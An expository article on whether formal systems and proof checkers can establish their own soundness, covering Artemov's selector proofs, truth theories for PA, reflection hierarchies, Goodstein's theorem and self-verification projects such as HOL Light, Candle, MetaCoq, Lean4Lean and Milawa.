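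The obvious objection is that proving a claim about each derivation separately does not prove it about all of them. Let C(x) be "x does not code a PA proof of 0=1", so that ∀x C(x) is Con(PA). By verifying the selector, PA proves ∀x □_PA C(x). To reach ∀x C(x), PA would also need ∀x □_PA C(x) → ∀x C(x), an instance of the uniform soundness schema in Feferman's form. Since PA already proves the antecedent, this instance is equivalent in PA to Con(PA).

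Artemov replies that he neither takes the step nor needs it. Every real derivation is finite, so its code is an ordinary number. The quantifier in ∀x C(x) also ranges over the extra elements of nonstandard models, some of which satisfy the formula "x codes a proof of 0=1" without coding any real derivation. For each ordinary number n, the selector outputs a particular proof, and PA can go from a particular proof to its conclusion.

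The reply explains how PA can prove each claim in the series without proving Con(PA), but it does not show that Con(PA) is too strong. In every other case we read arithmetic with x ranging over 0, 1, 2, ..., and on that reading Con(PA) means that no derivation in PA ends in 0=1. Nonstandard models explain why PA can't prove Con(PA), as they do for every other unprovable sentence. Self-trust matters for derivations that nobody has looked at, and the selector is of little use once we have a derivation, because we can look at its last line.

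In the same 2019 message, Heck considered the claim that PA proves, of each n, that C(n) is provable. Heck used the same two cases as in Weaver's example to show that quite weak arithmetic proves the corresponding claim for every theory containing Q, even for PA with 0=1 added as an axiom. Artemov answered that Heck had addressed a technical notion that Artemov's paper mentioned only to reject. Heck responded that Artemov's own proof was an informal version of the one under criticism.

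Artemov has since made explicit that a selector must also come from an informal mathematical argument that explains why a derivation can't end in a contradiction. The selector that works by Heck's two cases fails this requirement, because given a real derivation of 0=1 it would use the contradiction itself to "prove" that there was none. *Provability of Consistency* calls such selectors "gerrymandered". Artemov answers the objection that this brings in an informal judgement by saying that his opponents make one too when they choose Con(PA) over Rosser's formula as the real statement of consistency.

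Artemov is right about that, but the requirement doesn't help a reasoner who wonders whether to trust T. *Serial Properties* describes his preferred selector, which uses partial truth definitions, for any T that extends PA, without assuming that T is consistent. If T has 0=1 as an axiom, the selector still produces, for each derivation, a proof in T that the derivation is free of contradiction, even when the derivation consists of 0=1 alone. Artemov would say that the informal argument fails for this T because one of its axioms is false. But then the reasoner must already know that the axioms are acceptable, and Artemov writes that the value of such a proof depends on how much we trust T.

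*Properties of Selector Proofs* states that a system T has a selector proof of the consistency of a system W exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W), a result that first appeared in work by Aleksandar Ignjatović. Every system meets this condition when W is T, because it only has to prove "if T is consistent, then T is consistent". The condition fails when T is PA and W is PA + Con(PA). Selector proofs are therefore useful for extending confidence in one system to another, but T's selector proof of its own consistency adds no confidence in T.

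Artemov's *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) calls a selector proof compact if all the proofs the selector outputs use only axioms from one finite part of PA. PA can derive the general sentence ∀x F(x) from a compact selector proof, because PA proves the uniform soundness schema for each finite part of itself. *Provability of Consistency* concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only compact proofs of PA's consistency. Artemov's consistency proof is not compact, because longer derivations may contain more complex formulas and so need more of PA's induction axioms.

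Both sides agree on the mathematics, and the dispute is largely about which statement should be called "consistency". Grobner extends selector proofs to the standard set theory ZF but writes that they yield neither □_T φ → φ nor Con(T). *Provability of Consistency* claims that selector proofs remove a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI. A program could use a selector to certify any derivation it is given, but if it learned only that a proof of φ exists, the selector would not help it conclude φ.

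### A reasoner that does not know what it knows

Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* tries to avoid the limit within the logic of knowledge and belief. Here Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". Ahrenbach keeps the truth axiom, Kφ → φ, and requires that beliefs be consistent, so that an agent who believes φ does not also believe ¬φ. He gives up positive introspection, Kφ → KKφ and Bφ → BBφ, which corresponds to D3. Without it, the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails.

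Ahrenbach also rejects "overconfident belief", the principle that whoever believes φ believes that they know φ. Since knowledge implies belief, an overconfident agent who believed φ would also believe that they believed φ, which would bring back positive introspection. He replaces the principle with two weaker ones, which give two logics. In the stronger logic, an agent who believes φ must not believe that they don't know φ.

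Blocking Löb's theorem does not protect the knowledge half of these logics from contradiction. Ahrenbach insists that a language for human-like reasoners must contain self-referential sentences. Suppose one of them is a sentence γ for which the logic proves γ ↔ ¬Kγ. The truth axiom is the soundness schema with K in place of □, and Ahrenbach keeps the counterpart of D1, the rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves. The short argument against the schema therefore applies, and the logic proves both ¬Kγ and Kγ. Richard Montague published a general version of this result in 1963. Ahrenbach's logics are consistent as long as their language has no sentence like γ, but by his own account the standard logics of knowledge also avoid Löb's theorem under that condition.

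Belief is easier to reconcile with self-reference because logics of belief do not contain Bφ → φ. Feferman's 1960 formula satisfies D1 and D2, and PA proves that it never applies to a contradiction, so a belief operator with the corresponding properties can coexist with self-reference. But an agent with such beliefs can trust only that they do not conflict. If it finds a note showing that it once came to believe φ, the logic does not let it infer φ.

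Adding the missing trust as a belief, so that the agent believes Bφ → φ for every φ, makes its beliefs inconsistent. Take γ ↔ ¬Bγ this time. The agent believes both this equivalence and Bγ → γ, so it believes ¬Bγ and therefore γ. The logic has now proved Bγ, so the agent also believes Bγ, which contradicts its belief in ¬Bγ. An agent of this kind can still trust its beliefs about some chosen sentences. Ahrenbach shows with a small model that an agent can believe Bp → p for a single sentence p without believing p, which would be impossible if Löb's theorem applied.

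## When can one system prove that another is sound?

PA cannot prove its own soundness schema, but some stronger systems can. Adding the schema to PA as axioms, as described earlier, produces such a system but gives no reason to believe the schema. A more informative proof shows that PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so every theorem is true. This argument requires a truth predicate for PA's language, which PA does not have, by Tarski's theorem.

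### The soundness proof for PA

The usual method is to add a new symbol, True, with axioms that tie the truth of a sentence to the truth of its parts. Cieśliński, Łełyk and Wcisło (2021), in *The two halves of disjunctive correctness*, set the axioms out one by one. Apart from some technical ones, they are:

- s = t is true if and only if the terms s and t have the same value.
- ¬φ is true if and only if φ is not true.
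- φ ∧ ψ is true if and only if both φ and ψ are true, and φ ∨ ψ if and only if at least one of them is.
- ∀x φ(x) is true if and only if φ(n) is true for every number n, and ∃x φ(x) if and only if φ(n) is true for some n.

Here φ and ψ are variables that range over codes of sentences, so each axiom covers infinitely many cases. The theory CT(PA), where CT stands for compositional truth, consists of PA, these axioms, and induction for all formulas, including those that contain True.

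The proof first shows that PA's axioms are true. By the truth axiom for "for all", ∀x(x + 0 = x) is true if n + 0 = n is true for every n, and it is, because both sides have the value n. The other axioms about addition and multiplication are just as easy to check. There are infinitely many induction axioms, but one argument covers them all. Take any formula φ(x), and suppose that φ(0) is true and that whenever φ(n) is true, so is φ(n+1). Induction on n, applied to the formula True(φ(n)), shows that φ(n) is true for every n. Then ∀x φ(x) is true, as the induction axiom for φ requires. If φ contains further variables, the axiom begins with a block of universal quantifiers, and *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (Wcisło and Łełyk, 2017) uses a second induction, on the length of the block.

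Next we check that the rules of logic preserve truth. If φ → ψ and φ are both true, then ψ is true, because the truth of φ → ψ means that either φ is not true or ψ is. The other rules need similar checks. Since lines of a proof can contain free variables, we check that each line is true whatever terms we substitute for them.

CT(PA) can now prove, by induction on n, that every line of every PA proof with at most n lines is true. This holds for n = 0, since there are no lines. If it holds for n, it holds for n + 1, because the last line is either an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier lines, which are true. CT(PA) therefore proves global soundness, the statement that every sentence provable in PA is true.

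To get from global soundness back to the soundness schema, we have to remove the word "true". For each sentence φ, CT(PA) proves True(φ) ↔ φ by applying the truth axioms once for each logical symbol in φ. For example, ¬(0 = S0) is true if and only if 0 = S0 is not true, which holds if and only if 0 and S0 have different values. With these equivalences, global soundness implies every instance of the schema, and the same equivalences for formulas with a free variable give the uniform schema.

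### Where the proof needs induction for truth

The proof twice used induction on a formula containing True, once for the induction axioms and once for the length of proofs. Let CT⁻(PA) be the theory with the same truth axioms but with induction only for formulas of PA's language. Like CT(PA), it proves True(φ) ↔ φ for each φ. But it proves no sentence of arithmetic that PA doesn't prove, so it does not prove Con(PA), let alone the soundness schema. Kotlarski, Krajewski and Lachlan proved the essential result in 1981. Wcisło and Łełyk point out that the 1981 proof was for satisfaction, a slightly different notion from truth, and credit the result for truth to later work by Enayat, Visser and Leigh.

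*Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination* (2013) shows that we can add to the weak theory a single axiom stating that every induction axiom of PA is true, and still prove nothing new about numbers. So a reasoner can know that all the axioms are true and that each rule preserves truth, yet be unable to conclude that all theorems are true, because it lacks the necessary induction on the length of the proof.

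A fact about disjunctions makes this less strange. If φ₀ ∨ φ₁ ∨ ... ∨ φ_c is true, surely one of the φs is true. For a disjunction of three sentences, CT⁻(PA) proves this by applying the axiom for "or" twice. For a disjunction of arbitrary length, the natural proof removes one disjunct at a time, which takes induction on a statement about truth, and CT⁻(PA) lacks that induction. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that adding the principle "every true disjunction has a true disjunct" to CT⁻(PA) gives the same theory as adding global soundness. The converse principle, that a disjunction with a true disjunct is true, adds no new arithmetical theorems.

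Both theories are equivalent to CT⁻(PA) with induction for formulas about truth whose quantifiers are all bounded. Henryk Kotlarski published a proof that bounded induction suffices for global soundness, but Albert Visser and Richard Heck independently found a gap in it, and for a while nobody knew whether the result was true. Wcisło and Łełyk then showed that the theory with bounded induction proves arithmetical sentences that PA does not, and Łełyk later derived global soundness in that theory.

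### How ZF proves PA sound

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) can define truth for arithmetic, so it doesn't need a new symbol. The definition starts by treating numbers as sets: 0 is the empty set, 1 is {0}, 2 is {0, 1}, and so on. An axiom of ZF provides an infinite set containing all of these, and N is the smallest set that contains 0 and, whenever it contains n, also contains n + 1. Addition and multiplication are then sets of triples, with (2, 3, 5) in the first and (2, 3, 6) in the second.

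Next, we define truth in N within ZF by recursion on the structure of formulas. We define which equations hold, then which formulas with one logical symbol hold, then two, and so on, and collect the results into a single set. The case of ∀x φ(x) requires quantifying over all numbers at once, which is possible because N is a set. Tarski's theorem does not rule this out, because the definition is in the language of set theory and covers only sentences of arithmetic.

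ZF also needs no extra axiom for induction on statements about truth. For any property that ZF can define, the numbers with that property form a set. If this set contains 0 and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, it is all of N, because N is the smallest such set. "Every line of every PA proof with at most n lines is true in N" is one such property, so ZF can repeat the argument above and prove □_PA φ → φ for every sentence φ of arithmetic, with φ read as a sentence about the numbers ZF constructs.

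ZF cannot prove its own soundness this way. Its quantifiers range over all sets, and the collection of all sets is not a set, so no set can serve as the domain, as N does in the recursive definition of truth for arithmetic.

### How far PA can vouch for its own parts

PA can nevertheless carry out the soundness proof for any finite number of its axioms. The partial truth predicates described earlier, one for each limit on quantifier alternations, are ordinary formulas of PA, so induction for them is already an axiom. A proof from simple axioms may pass through far more complicated formulas, but it can be rewritten, by Gerhard Gentzen's cut-elimination theorem, so that it contains only pieces of the axioms and the conclusion. For a given conclusion, a single partial truth predicate then covers every line of the rewritten proof.

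Let PA_k be the first k axioms of PA in some fixed list. For each k, PA proves the soundness schema for PA_k. These proofs do not together show that PA is sound, even though every PA proof uses finitely many axioms and is therefore also a proof in some PA_k. Someone who learns only □_PA φ does not know which k to use, so they would need the single statement that, for every k, PA_k is sound for φ. PA's separate proofs cannot be combined into a proof of that statement, because they use more and more complicated truth predicates as k grows, and one proof can contain only finitely many of them.

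PA also proves reflection when we limit the length of the proofs instead of the axioms. For each fixed n, it proves that if φ has a proof of size at most n, then φ. This extends the small reflection described earlier from one given text to all texts up to a fixed size, and the same argument works because PA can check them all. The general statement for every n is the full schema, which PA does not prove. Nogina shows that there are infinitely many principles between reflection for a single given proof and the full schema. Each adds another layer of "PA proves that" to the statement that a given text is a proof, and each is strictly stronger than the one before it but weaker than the schema.

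Checking every text is infeasible, since there are more than 10³⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 bits, but PA has a shorter way to rule out short contradictions. Let Con_n(T) be the statement that T has no proof of 0=1 of length at most n. In *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, Pudlák (2016) recounts that Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 how long a proof of Con_n(T) in T must be. Friedman had shown that the length is at least n^ε, for some ε > 0 that depends on T. His argument adapts Gödel's, using a sentence which states that it has no T-proof of length at most n. The sentence is true, so any proof of it is longer than n, and T can derive it from a statement of bounded consistency in a few steps.

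Pudlák answered Friedman's question in 1986 by proving that a polynomial in n is enough for a wide class of theories that includes PA and ZF. A proof of length n contains only formulas of limited complexity, so a partial truth predicate can replace the enumeration of texts. The hard part is keeping the predicate and the proofs about it short. Pudlák gives tighter bounds for finitely axiomatized theories that can code finite sequences. If the proof system has a rule for naming an object that is known to exist, the shortest proof has length at least on the order of n/log² n and at most on the order of n.

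A system that proves Con(PA) can prove Con_n(PA) by substituting n for a variable, and the length of the resulting proof grows only like the number of digits of n. By Friedman's bound, PA's own proofs of Con_n(PA) must grow at least like n^ε. This gives a roundabout proof of Gödel's theorem, because if PA proved Con(PA), its proofs of Con_n(PA) would be shorter than the bound allows.

It is less clear whether a system has short proofs of bounded consistency for stronger systems. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) states a conjecture of Pudlák's that T has no proofs of polynomial length for the bounded consistency of T + Con(T). The general conjecture behind this one implies that P ≠ NP, the best-known unproved claim in computer science. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) imagines a sceptic about PA, called Ulphia, who finds only bounded consistency meaningful and accepts only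 some system weaker than PA. If the conjectured bounds hold, a proof that she accepts can exclude only those contradictions in PA whose proofs are much shorter than the proof itself, so she would have little reason to stop looking for a contradiction.

### Adding the schema again and again

T+1 is T with its uniform soundness schema added as axioms. T+1 proves that T is sound but does not prove its own soundness. For that we can form T+2, which is T with the uniform soundness schema for T+1 added. T+2 contains T+1, because for any theorem of T+1, T+2 can prove that T+1 proves it and then use the schema to derive the theorem itself. T+3 and later systems are built in the same way.

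The union of all these systems is T+ω, where ω is the first position after all the finite ones. Any proof in T+ω uses finitely many axioms and so belongs to some T+n. T+ω proves each T+n sound but does not prove its own soundness schema, and we can go on to T+(ω+1), T+(ω+2) and beyond. The positions in this longer count are the ordinals. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* defines the system at a successor ordinal, T+(α+1), as T plus the uniform soundness schema for T+α. At a limit ordinal such as ω, which has no immediate predecessor, T+α is the union of all the earlier systems.

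For T+α to be a formal system, a computer must be able to recognise its axioms, so the definition needs a way of coding ordinals as numbers. According to *Feferman Completeness*, the number of repetitions reflects the strength of the resulting theory only for natural codes. If T's axioms are true, so are the axioms of every T+α. The proof of this uses induction along the ordinals and takes place in a sufficiently strong theory outside the sequence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory*. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who accepts T may accept the later theories in the sequence without such a proof.

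Global soundness for PA, together with the truth axioms, proves every sentence of arithmetic that infinitely many of these steps would prove. PA+1 adds to PA axioms of the form ∀x(□_PA φ(x) → φ(x)). By the truth axioms, such an axiom is true if φ(n) is true whenever PA proves it, which global soundness guarantees. So all the axioms of PA+1 are true. Global soundness also implies that logic preserves truth, so every theorem of PA+1 is true. The same argument then shows that every theorem of PA+2 is true, and so on. *Local collection scheme and end-extensions of models of compositional truth* (2020) reports a result, going back to Kotlarski, that the truth axioms with global soundness for PA prove exactly the same sentences of arithmetic as PA+ω.

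### Goodstein sequences

So far, our examples of sentences that PA+1 can prove but PA can't are about proofs. Reuben Goodstein's 1944 theorem is an example about ordinary numbers.

Write a number in base 2, and write the exponents in base 2 as well, and their exponents, until no number larger than 2 appears. Change every 2 into a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in the same nested way in base 3, change every 3 into a 4, subtract 1, and continue. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins like this:

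| Base | Value | In nested notation | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The values keep growing for a very long time, but Goodstein's theorem is that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. For the sequence that starts from 4, the number of steps this takes has more than 100 million digits.

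We can see why from the last column, which replaces the base with ω, an ordinal larger than every ordinary number. The resulting expressions are also ordinals, and we compare them by looking at the highest power of ω first, as we would with numbers in a very large base. Changing the base from 4 to 5 doesn't change the ordinal, since both become ω, but subtracting 1 makes it smaller. So the ordinals decrease at every step even while the numbers grow. A descending sequence of ordinals can't go on forever, so the sequence of numbers must stop, and it stops only at 0.

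Every ordinal that arises in this way lies below one of the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. The first ordinal above all these towers is called ε₀. Every ordinal below ε₀ has a finite expression built from 0, addition and powers of ω, so we can code these ordinals as numbers and compute within arithmetic which of two is larger.

Induction up to an ordinal α is the principle that if φ holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then φ holds of every ordinal below α. Gentzen showed that PA proves this principle for each fixed ordinal below ε₀, the limit of the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on. His method moves from each tower to the next. Given φ, let φ′(α) be the statement "for every β, if φ holds of everything below β, it holds of everything below β + ω^α". If PA can prove induction up to α for φ′, it can prove induction up to ω^α for φ. But φ′ is more complicated than φ,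 so each further tower requires induction for a more complicated formula, and no single PA proof covers all the towers.

For any starting number m, the ordinals in the sequence stay below some tower whose height PA can compute from m, so PA proves that the sequence from m reaches 0. Gentzen's construction is also uniform, so a simple program can write out the required proof for any given m, and PA can verify that the program always succeeds. Let G(m) be the statement "the sequence from m reaches 0". Then PA proves ∀m □_PA G(m). The fact that each true G(m) has a proof by direct calculation would not be enough for PA to prove this, because PA would first have to prove that the calculation ends.

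Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove ∀m G(m). One reason is that the number of steps grows faster, as m increases, than any computable function that PA can prove is defined for every input. PA+1 proves ∀m G(m) with one more line, which uses the uniform schema in Feferman's form to get from "every G(m) is provable" to "every G(m) holds".

Goodstein saw the connection with Gentzen. He originally titled his paper *A note on Gentzen's theorem*, according to *Goodstein revisited* (2014), which argues that he could easily have found a result of this kind himself. *Goodstein at the Second Threshold* (2026) applies the method to ID₂, a theory of repeated inductive definitions much stronger than PA, by constructing a version of the sequences whose termination is unprovable in ID₂.

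### The soundness schema as induction up to ε₀

Kreisel and Lévy proved that PA with its uniform soundness schema proves the same sentences as PA with induction up to ε₀ for all formulas. Both systems prove Goodstein's theorem, for example.

One direction follows the argument about Goodstein sequences. PA proves that, for every α below ε₀, PA proves induction up to α for φ. The uniform schema then gives induction up to every such α, and together these cases give induction up to ε₀. *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) uses a similar argument to match a restricted soundness schema with a restricted form of this induction.

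The other direction is again a soundness proof, which *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) describes. The argument first translates a PA proof into the system described earlier, in which a rule with infinitely many premises replaces induction. It then eliminates the detours, as in Gentzen's theorem, so that only pieces of the conclusion remain and a partial truth predicate covers all of them. The resulting proof is an infinite tree whose height is an ordinal below ε₀, and induction on this height shows that every line is true. This induction plays the same role as induction on the number of lines in CT(PA), but it is longer, and it uses a truth predicate that PA can define.

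The match turns a claim about proofs into a claim about descending sequences of finite expressions, which some people find easier to judge. How much this helps depends on what they doubted. Gentzen's proof of PA's consistency needs induction up to ε₀ only for properties that a computer can check, so someone who distrusts induction for complicated formulas may learn something from it. The full schema requires induction up to ε₀ for every formula of arithmetic, which that person has no reason to accept.

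### What the verifier has assumed

The soundness proof in CT(PA) uses induction to show that the induction axioms are true, so it should not persuade anyone who doubts induction. For each of the other axioms φ, the proof likewise relies on φ to show that φ is true.

PA plus ¬Con(PA), the consistent but unsound system S from earlier, shows that a soundness proof can be worthless even when every step is correct. Suppose we add True to S, with the truth axioms and full induction. The new system proves that the axioms of PA are true by the usual argument. It also proves that ¬Con(PA) is true, because it has ¬Con(PA) as an axiom and proves True(φ) ↔ φ for each φ. The rules preserve truth, so it proves that every theorem of S is true. But the new system also contains CT(PA), so it proves Con(PA) and is inconsistent. Pudlák makes the general point that a consistency proof is useless if it is given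 in a theory that we don't already believe to be consistent.

A soundness proof can still catch errors in the rules. Suppose a system lets us replace a universally quantified variable with any other variable, without checking whether another quantifier captures the new one. From "for every x there is a y greater than x" we could then derive "there is a y greater than y". The proof that the rules preserve truth fails at this rule, which exposes the mistake even to a reader who accepts all the system's axioms. Halbach stresses that soundness proofs are not trivial, because logicians have made bad mistakes in formulating their calculi. Developers of proof checkers want the same protection when they verify their programs.

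A stronger system's axioms usually assume more. ZF proves PA sound, but it also assumes that infinite sets exist, which PA does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) notes that nobody can establish the consistency of set theory without assumptions that go beyond it. Someone who is unsure about ZF will rarely be more confident in those further assumptions.

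## Has a working proof checker been proved sound?

A proof that PA is sound concerns a formal system, but in practice people rely on a program that implements one. The machine that printed "proved: φ" in the opening example had to work as designed, and for a real checker that involves two separate claims. With the soundness of the system T that it checks, a user has to accept three:

- The logic is sound: if T proves φ, then φ.
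- The program follows the logic: if it accepts a text as a proof of φ, then T proves φ.
- The machine follows the program: the compiled code does what the source code describes.

Gödel's theorem is an obstacle only to proving that the logic is sound. Whether the program follows the logic is a question about finite texts and mechanical tests, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the theorems are true. PA can prove that a checker follows its logic even when that logic is inconsistent, such as PA with 0=1 as an extra axiom. Whether compiled code behaves like its source doesn't depend on the soundness of T either.

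All three claims matter most when nobody can read the proof. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis written as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Anyone who accepts that proof is trusting that Lean checked it correctly.

### HOL Light verified in HOL Light

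HOL Light is a proof checker for higher-order logic (HOL), which lets us quantify over functions and sets as well as individuals. Only its kernel, about 400 lines of code in the language OCaml, can create theorems. Bugs elsewhere can stop a proof from going through, but they can't produce a false theorem if the kernel works and OCaml protects it. Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, set out to verify the kernel using HOL Light itself.

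If HOL is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so Harrison proved two related results. Ordinary HOL proves the soundness and consistency of HOL without its axiom of infinity. HOL with one extra axiom about large sets proves the same for full HOL.

Both proofs interpret every type of HOL as a set. The basic types are the truth values and the individuals, and any two types have a type of functions between them. Without the axiom of infinity, one individual is enough, so every type is finite and full HOL has an infinite set that can hold them all. With the axiom, there are at least as many individuals as natural numbers. The types then include one as large as the set of all sets of numbers, another as large as the set of all sets of those, and so on, and HOL can't prove that any one set is large enough to hold them all. Harrison's extra axiom supplies a set that is larger than the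 natural numbers and larger than the power set of any smaller set. ZF proves that such a set exists, so the assumption is modest. The rest of the argument, which checks that each rule preserves truth, is nearly the same in both proofs.

The result for HOL without infinity is still useful because it covers most of what worried Harrison. He reports that almost all the implementation bugs in HOL systems had involved renaming variables. In HOL, a variable is a name together with a type, so a function can take a truth value called x and return a fixed object of type α that is also called x. If we replace α with the type of truth values without renaming anything, the two variables become one, and the constant function becomes one that returns its input. A kernel with this bug allows a contradiction to be proved with or without the axiom of infinity, so either of Harrison's proofs would expose the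 bug.

A bug in HOL Light could have let through a faulty proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison thinks a bug that nobody had noticed before is unlikely to have shown up in this particular proof. He also points out that HOL Light can export its proofs for checking in Isabelle/HOL, which implements a similar logic with quite different code.

Harrison's work did not cover the machine or all of the program. He translated the OCaml code into logical functions by hand and left out the rules for defining new constants and types. He also knew that OCaml let programs alter strings of text after creating them, so the language protected the kernel's objects imperfectly.

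### From definitions to machine code

The definition rules need checking, because one of them was wrong in early versions of HOL. It allowed the right-hand side of a definition to mention a type that did not appear in the constant being defined. Harrison gives this as an example of an error in the logic itself. Suppose c is defined as "any two objects of type α are equal". Then c is true when α has one element and false when α is the type of truth values. Since c is a single constant, this is a contradiction, and a program that followed the logic exactly could still prove 0=1.

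Kumar, Arthan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, used HOL4, another checker for higher-order logic, to extend Harrison's soundness proof to the definition rules. They also produced an implementation of the kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and proved that it follows the inference rules. Harrison's stronger result needed a new axiom, whereas their theorem assumes that some type has a membership relation that obeys the usual axioms of set theory. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, explain that this assumption covers the soundness of the rules, but that a model of full HOL also requires an infinite set. HOL4 can't prove these assumptions without proving its own logic consistent.

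In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented Candle, which extends this work to a complete prover. Candle is a version of HOL Light written in CakeML. Its main theorem, which they proved in HOL4, is that every fact the machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic, so it covers the logic, the program and the compiled code. The theorem still depends on the set-theoretic assumption and on a mathematical description of the processor. Anyone who relies on Candle also has to trust that HOL4 checked this proof correctly.

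### Why checking and consistency mix in Coq and Lean

In Coq (now called Rocq) and Lean, a theorem is a type and a proof of it is an expression of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the expression's type and compares it with the theorem. The comparison may require running programs that occur inside the types, so the check might never finish if one of those programs doesn't stop.

If every well-typed expression in Coq eventually computes to a final form, a property called normalisation, then Coq is consistent. This is because a proof of a contradiction would have a final form too, and none of the possible final forms proves a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if Coq is consistent, it can't prove that its own expressions normalise. In MetaCoq, a project to verify a Coq checker in Coq, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues therefore assumed normalisation. From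 this assumption they proved that their checker accepts only well-typed expressions, and later that it accepts all of them. Even the proof that the program follows the logic needs the assumption, because it has to show that the checker stops.

Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, notes that MetaCoq also assumes the correctness of the part of the kernel that decides which recursive definitions are safe, and that this part has caused soundness bugs in Coq before. At the time, MetaCoq couldn't check Coq's standard library because it lacked some features the library uses.

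Carneiro's own checker, Lean4Lean, checks Lean proofs and is itself written in Lean. He could not copy MetaCoq's assumption that computation always ends, because Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel had found a Lean expression whose computation never does. Lean4Lean therefore limits nested calls to 1,000 and stops with an error if it reaches the limit. The limit can't make the checker unsound, because a proof that triggers the error is not accepted. It was also high enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. That took Lean4Lean 59 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for Lean's usual kernel, which is written in C++.

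The proof that Lean4Lean follows Lean's logic is unfinished. Carneiro proved some basic facts about Lean's typing rules, but the proof also requires that an expression have essentially only one type. He published a proof of this in 2019 but later found an error in it, so he now lists the claim as a conjecture. The soundness of the logic doesn't depend on this conjecture. Carneiro had shown that Lean 3 is consistent if ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) is consistent with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets too large for ZFC to prove that they exist. That argument doesn't directly apply to Lean 4, whose kernel has new features, though he expects the main results to survive at least one of them. For now, Lean4Lean is valuable as a second implementation.

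### Milawa's self-extension

All these projects prove something about a finished checker, but Milawa, which Jared Davis built for his 2009 thesis *A self-verifying theorem prover*, can replace its own checker while running. Milawa's logic is a simple theory of recursive functions on lists and symbols, so it can describe proofs and proof checkers directly.

Milawa starts with a small checker, A, that accepts only elementary steps. Proofs made only of such steps become far too long. Suppose we have proved φ₁ → φ₂, φ₂ → φ₃ and so on up to φ₉₉ → φ₁₀₀, and want to prove φ₁ → φ₁₀₀. If A can join only two implications at a time, this takes 98 steps. We would like a checker, B, that accepts the same inference as a single step.

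The user writes B as a function in Milawa's logic and then proves the following statement, with A checking the proof:

For every x and φ, if B accepts x as a proof of φ, then A accepts some p as a proof of φ.

To prove it, we describe how to expand each of B's large steps into small ones. For a chain of implications, the expansion joins the first two, then joins the result to the third, and so on. Induction on the length of the chain shows that A would accept the expanded proof. Once A has checked this argument, Milawa replaces A with B, and nobody has to carry out the expansion. The user can then write a more powerful checker C and prove the same statement about it using B's larger steps. Davis repeated the process until the checker accepted whole rewriting and induction tactics as single steps.

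This statement compares two notions of proof and doesn't mention truth, so Milawa can prove it without proving its own consistency. Milawa doesn't need the soundness schema afterwards either. When B accepts a proof of φ, the program adds φ to its list of theorems without proving □φ → φ inside the logic. This is close to the weaker rule from the discussion of Löb's theorem, which allows a reasoner who has proved □φ to conclude φ.

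A person who relies on Milawa still needs to trust its logic, and consistency alone is not enough. The system S, which is PA plus ¬Con(PA), is consistent but unsound. S proves that PA is inconsistent, so it proves that every sentence has a proof in PA and therefore in S. Let B be a program that accepts any text as a proof of any sentence. S therefore proves that every sentence B accepts has a proof in S. A checker for S that worked like Milawa would install B and then accept 0=1. Replacing a checker in this way is safe only if the logic proves no false claims about which proofs exist.

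In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2014), Magnus Myreen and Davis described a proof in HOL4 that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel, including the replacement step, follows the logic. They combined this with an earlier proof about Jitawa, the program that runs Milawa's Lisp code, so the result extends to machine code, as Candle's does.

In 1979, before Milawa, Martin Davis and Jacob Schwartz proposed that a proof checker could safely accept a new rule of inference once it had checked a proof that the rule yields no new theorems. Such extensions shorten proofs, but people disagree about how useful that is. Fallenstein and Kumar cite a 1995 survey in which Harrison found no evidence that such methods had made an otherwise infeasible proof feasible, though he allowed that some speed-ups were significant. They also mention the formal proof of the four-colour theorem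 in Coq, where a library for replacing long derivations with computation was instrumental.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies a similar test to programs. It describes a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each level can change how the level below works, but only with a proof, checked by Lean, that everything the old interpreter could do still works the same way. The system accepts a change that lets a number act as a function, so that (2 3 4) means 2 × 3 × 4, and rejects one that doubles every numerical result. The rules for accepting changes can also change if the level above approves. This short invited paper contains no new theorem about soundness schemas, and it lists the proof theory of repeated reflection among its open questions.

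### A soundness principle in HOL4

Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to prove "if HOL proves φ, then φ" as a theorem of HOL4. They distinguish an outer HOL, in which HOL4 works, from an inner HOL, which is a description of that logic within HOL4. Inner HOL's formulas are data, like the coded sentences of PA. Kumar and colleagues had already proved inner HOL sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true in every model of inner HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar's new work was to get from "φ is true in a model", which is a statement about sets in that model, to φ itself, which may be about numbers, lists or computer programs.

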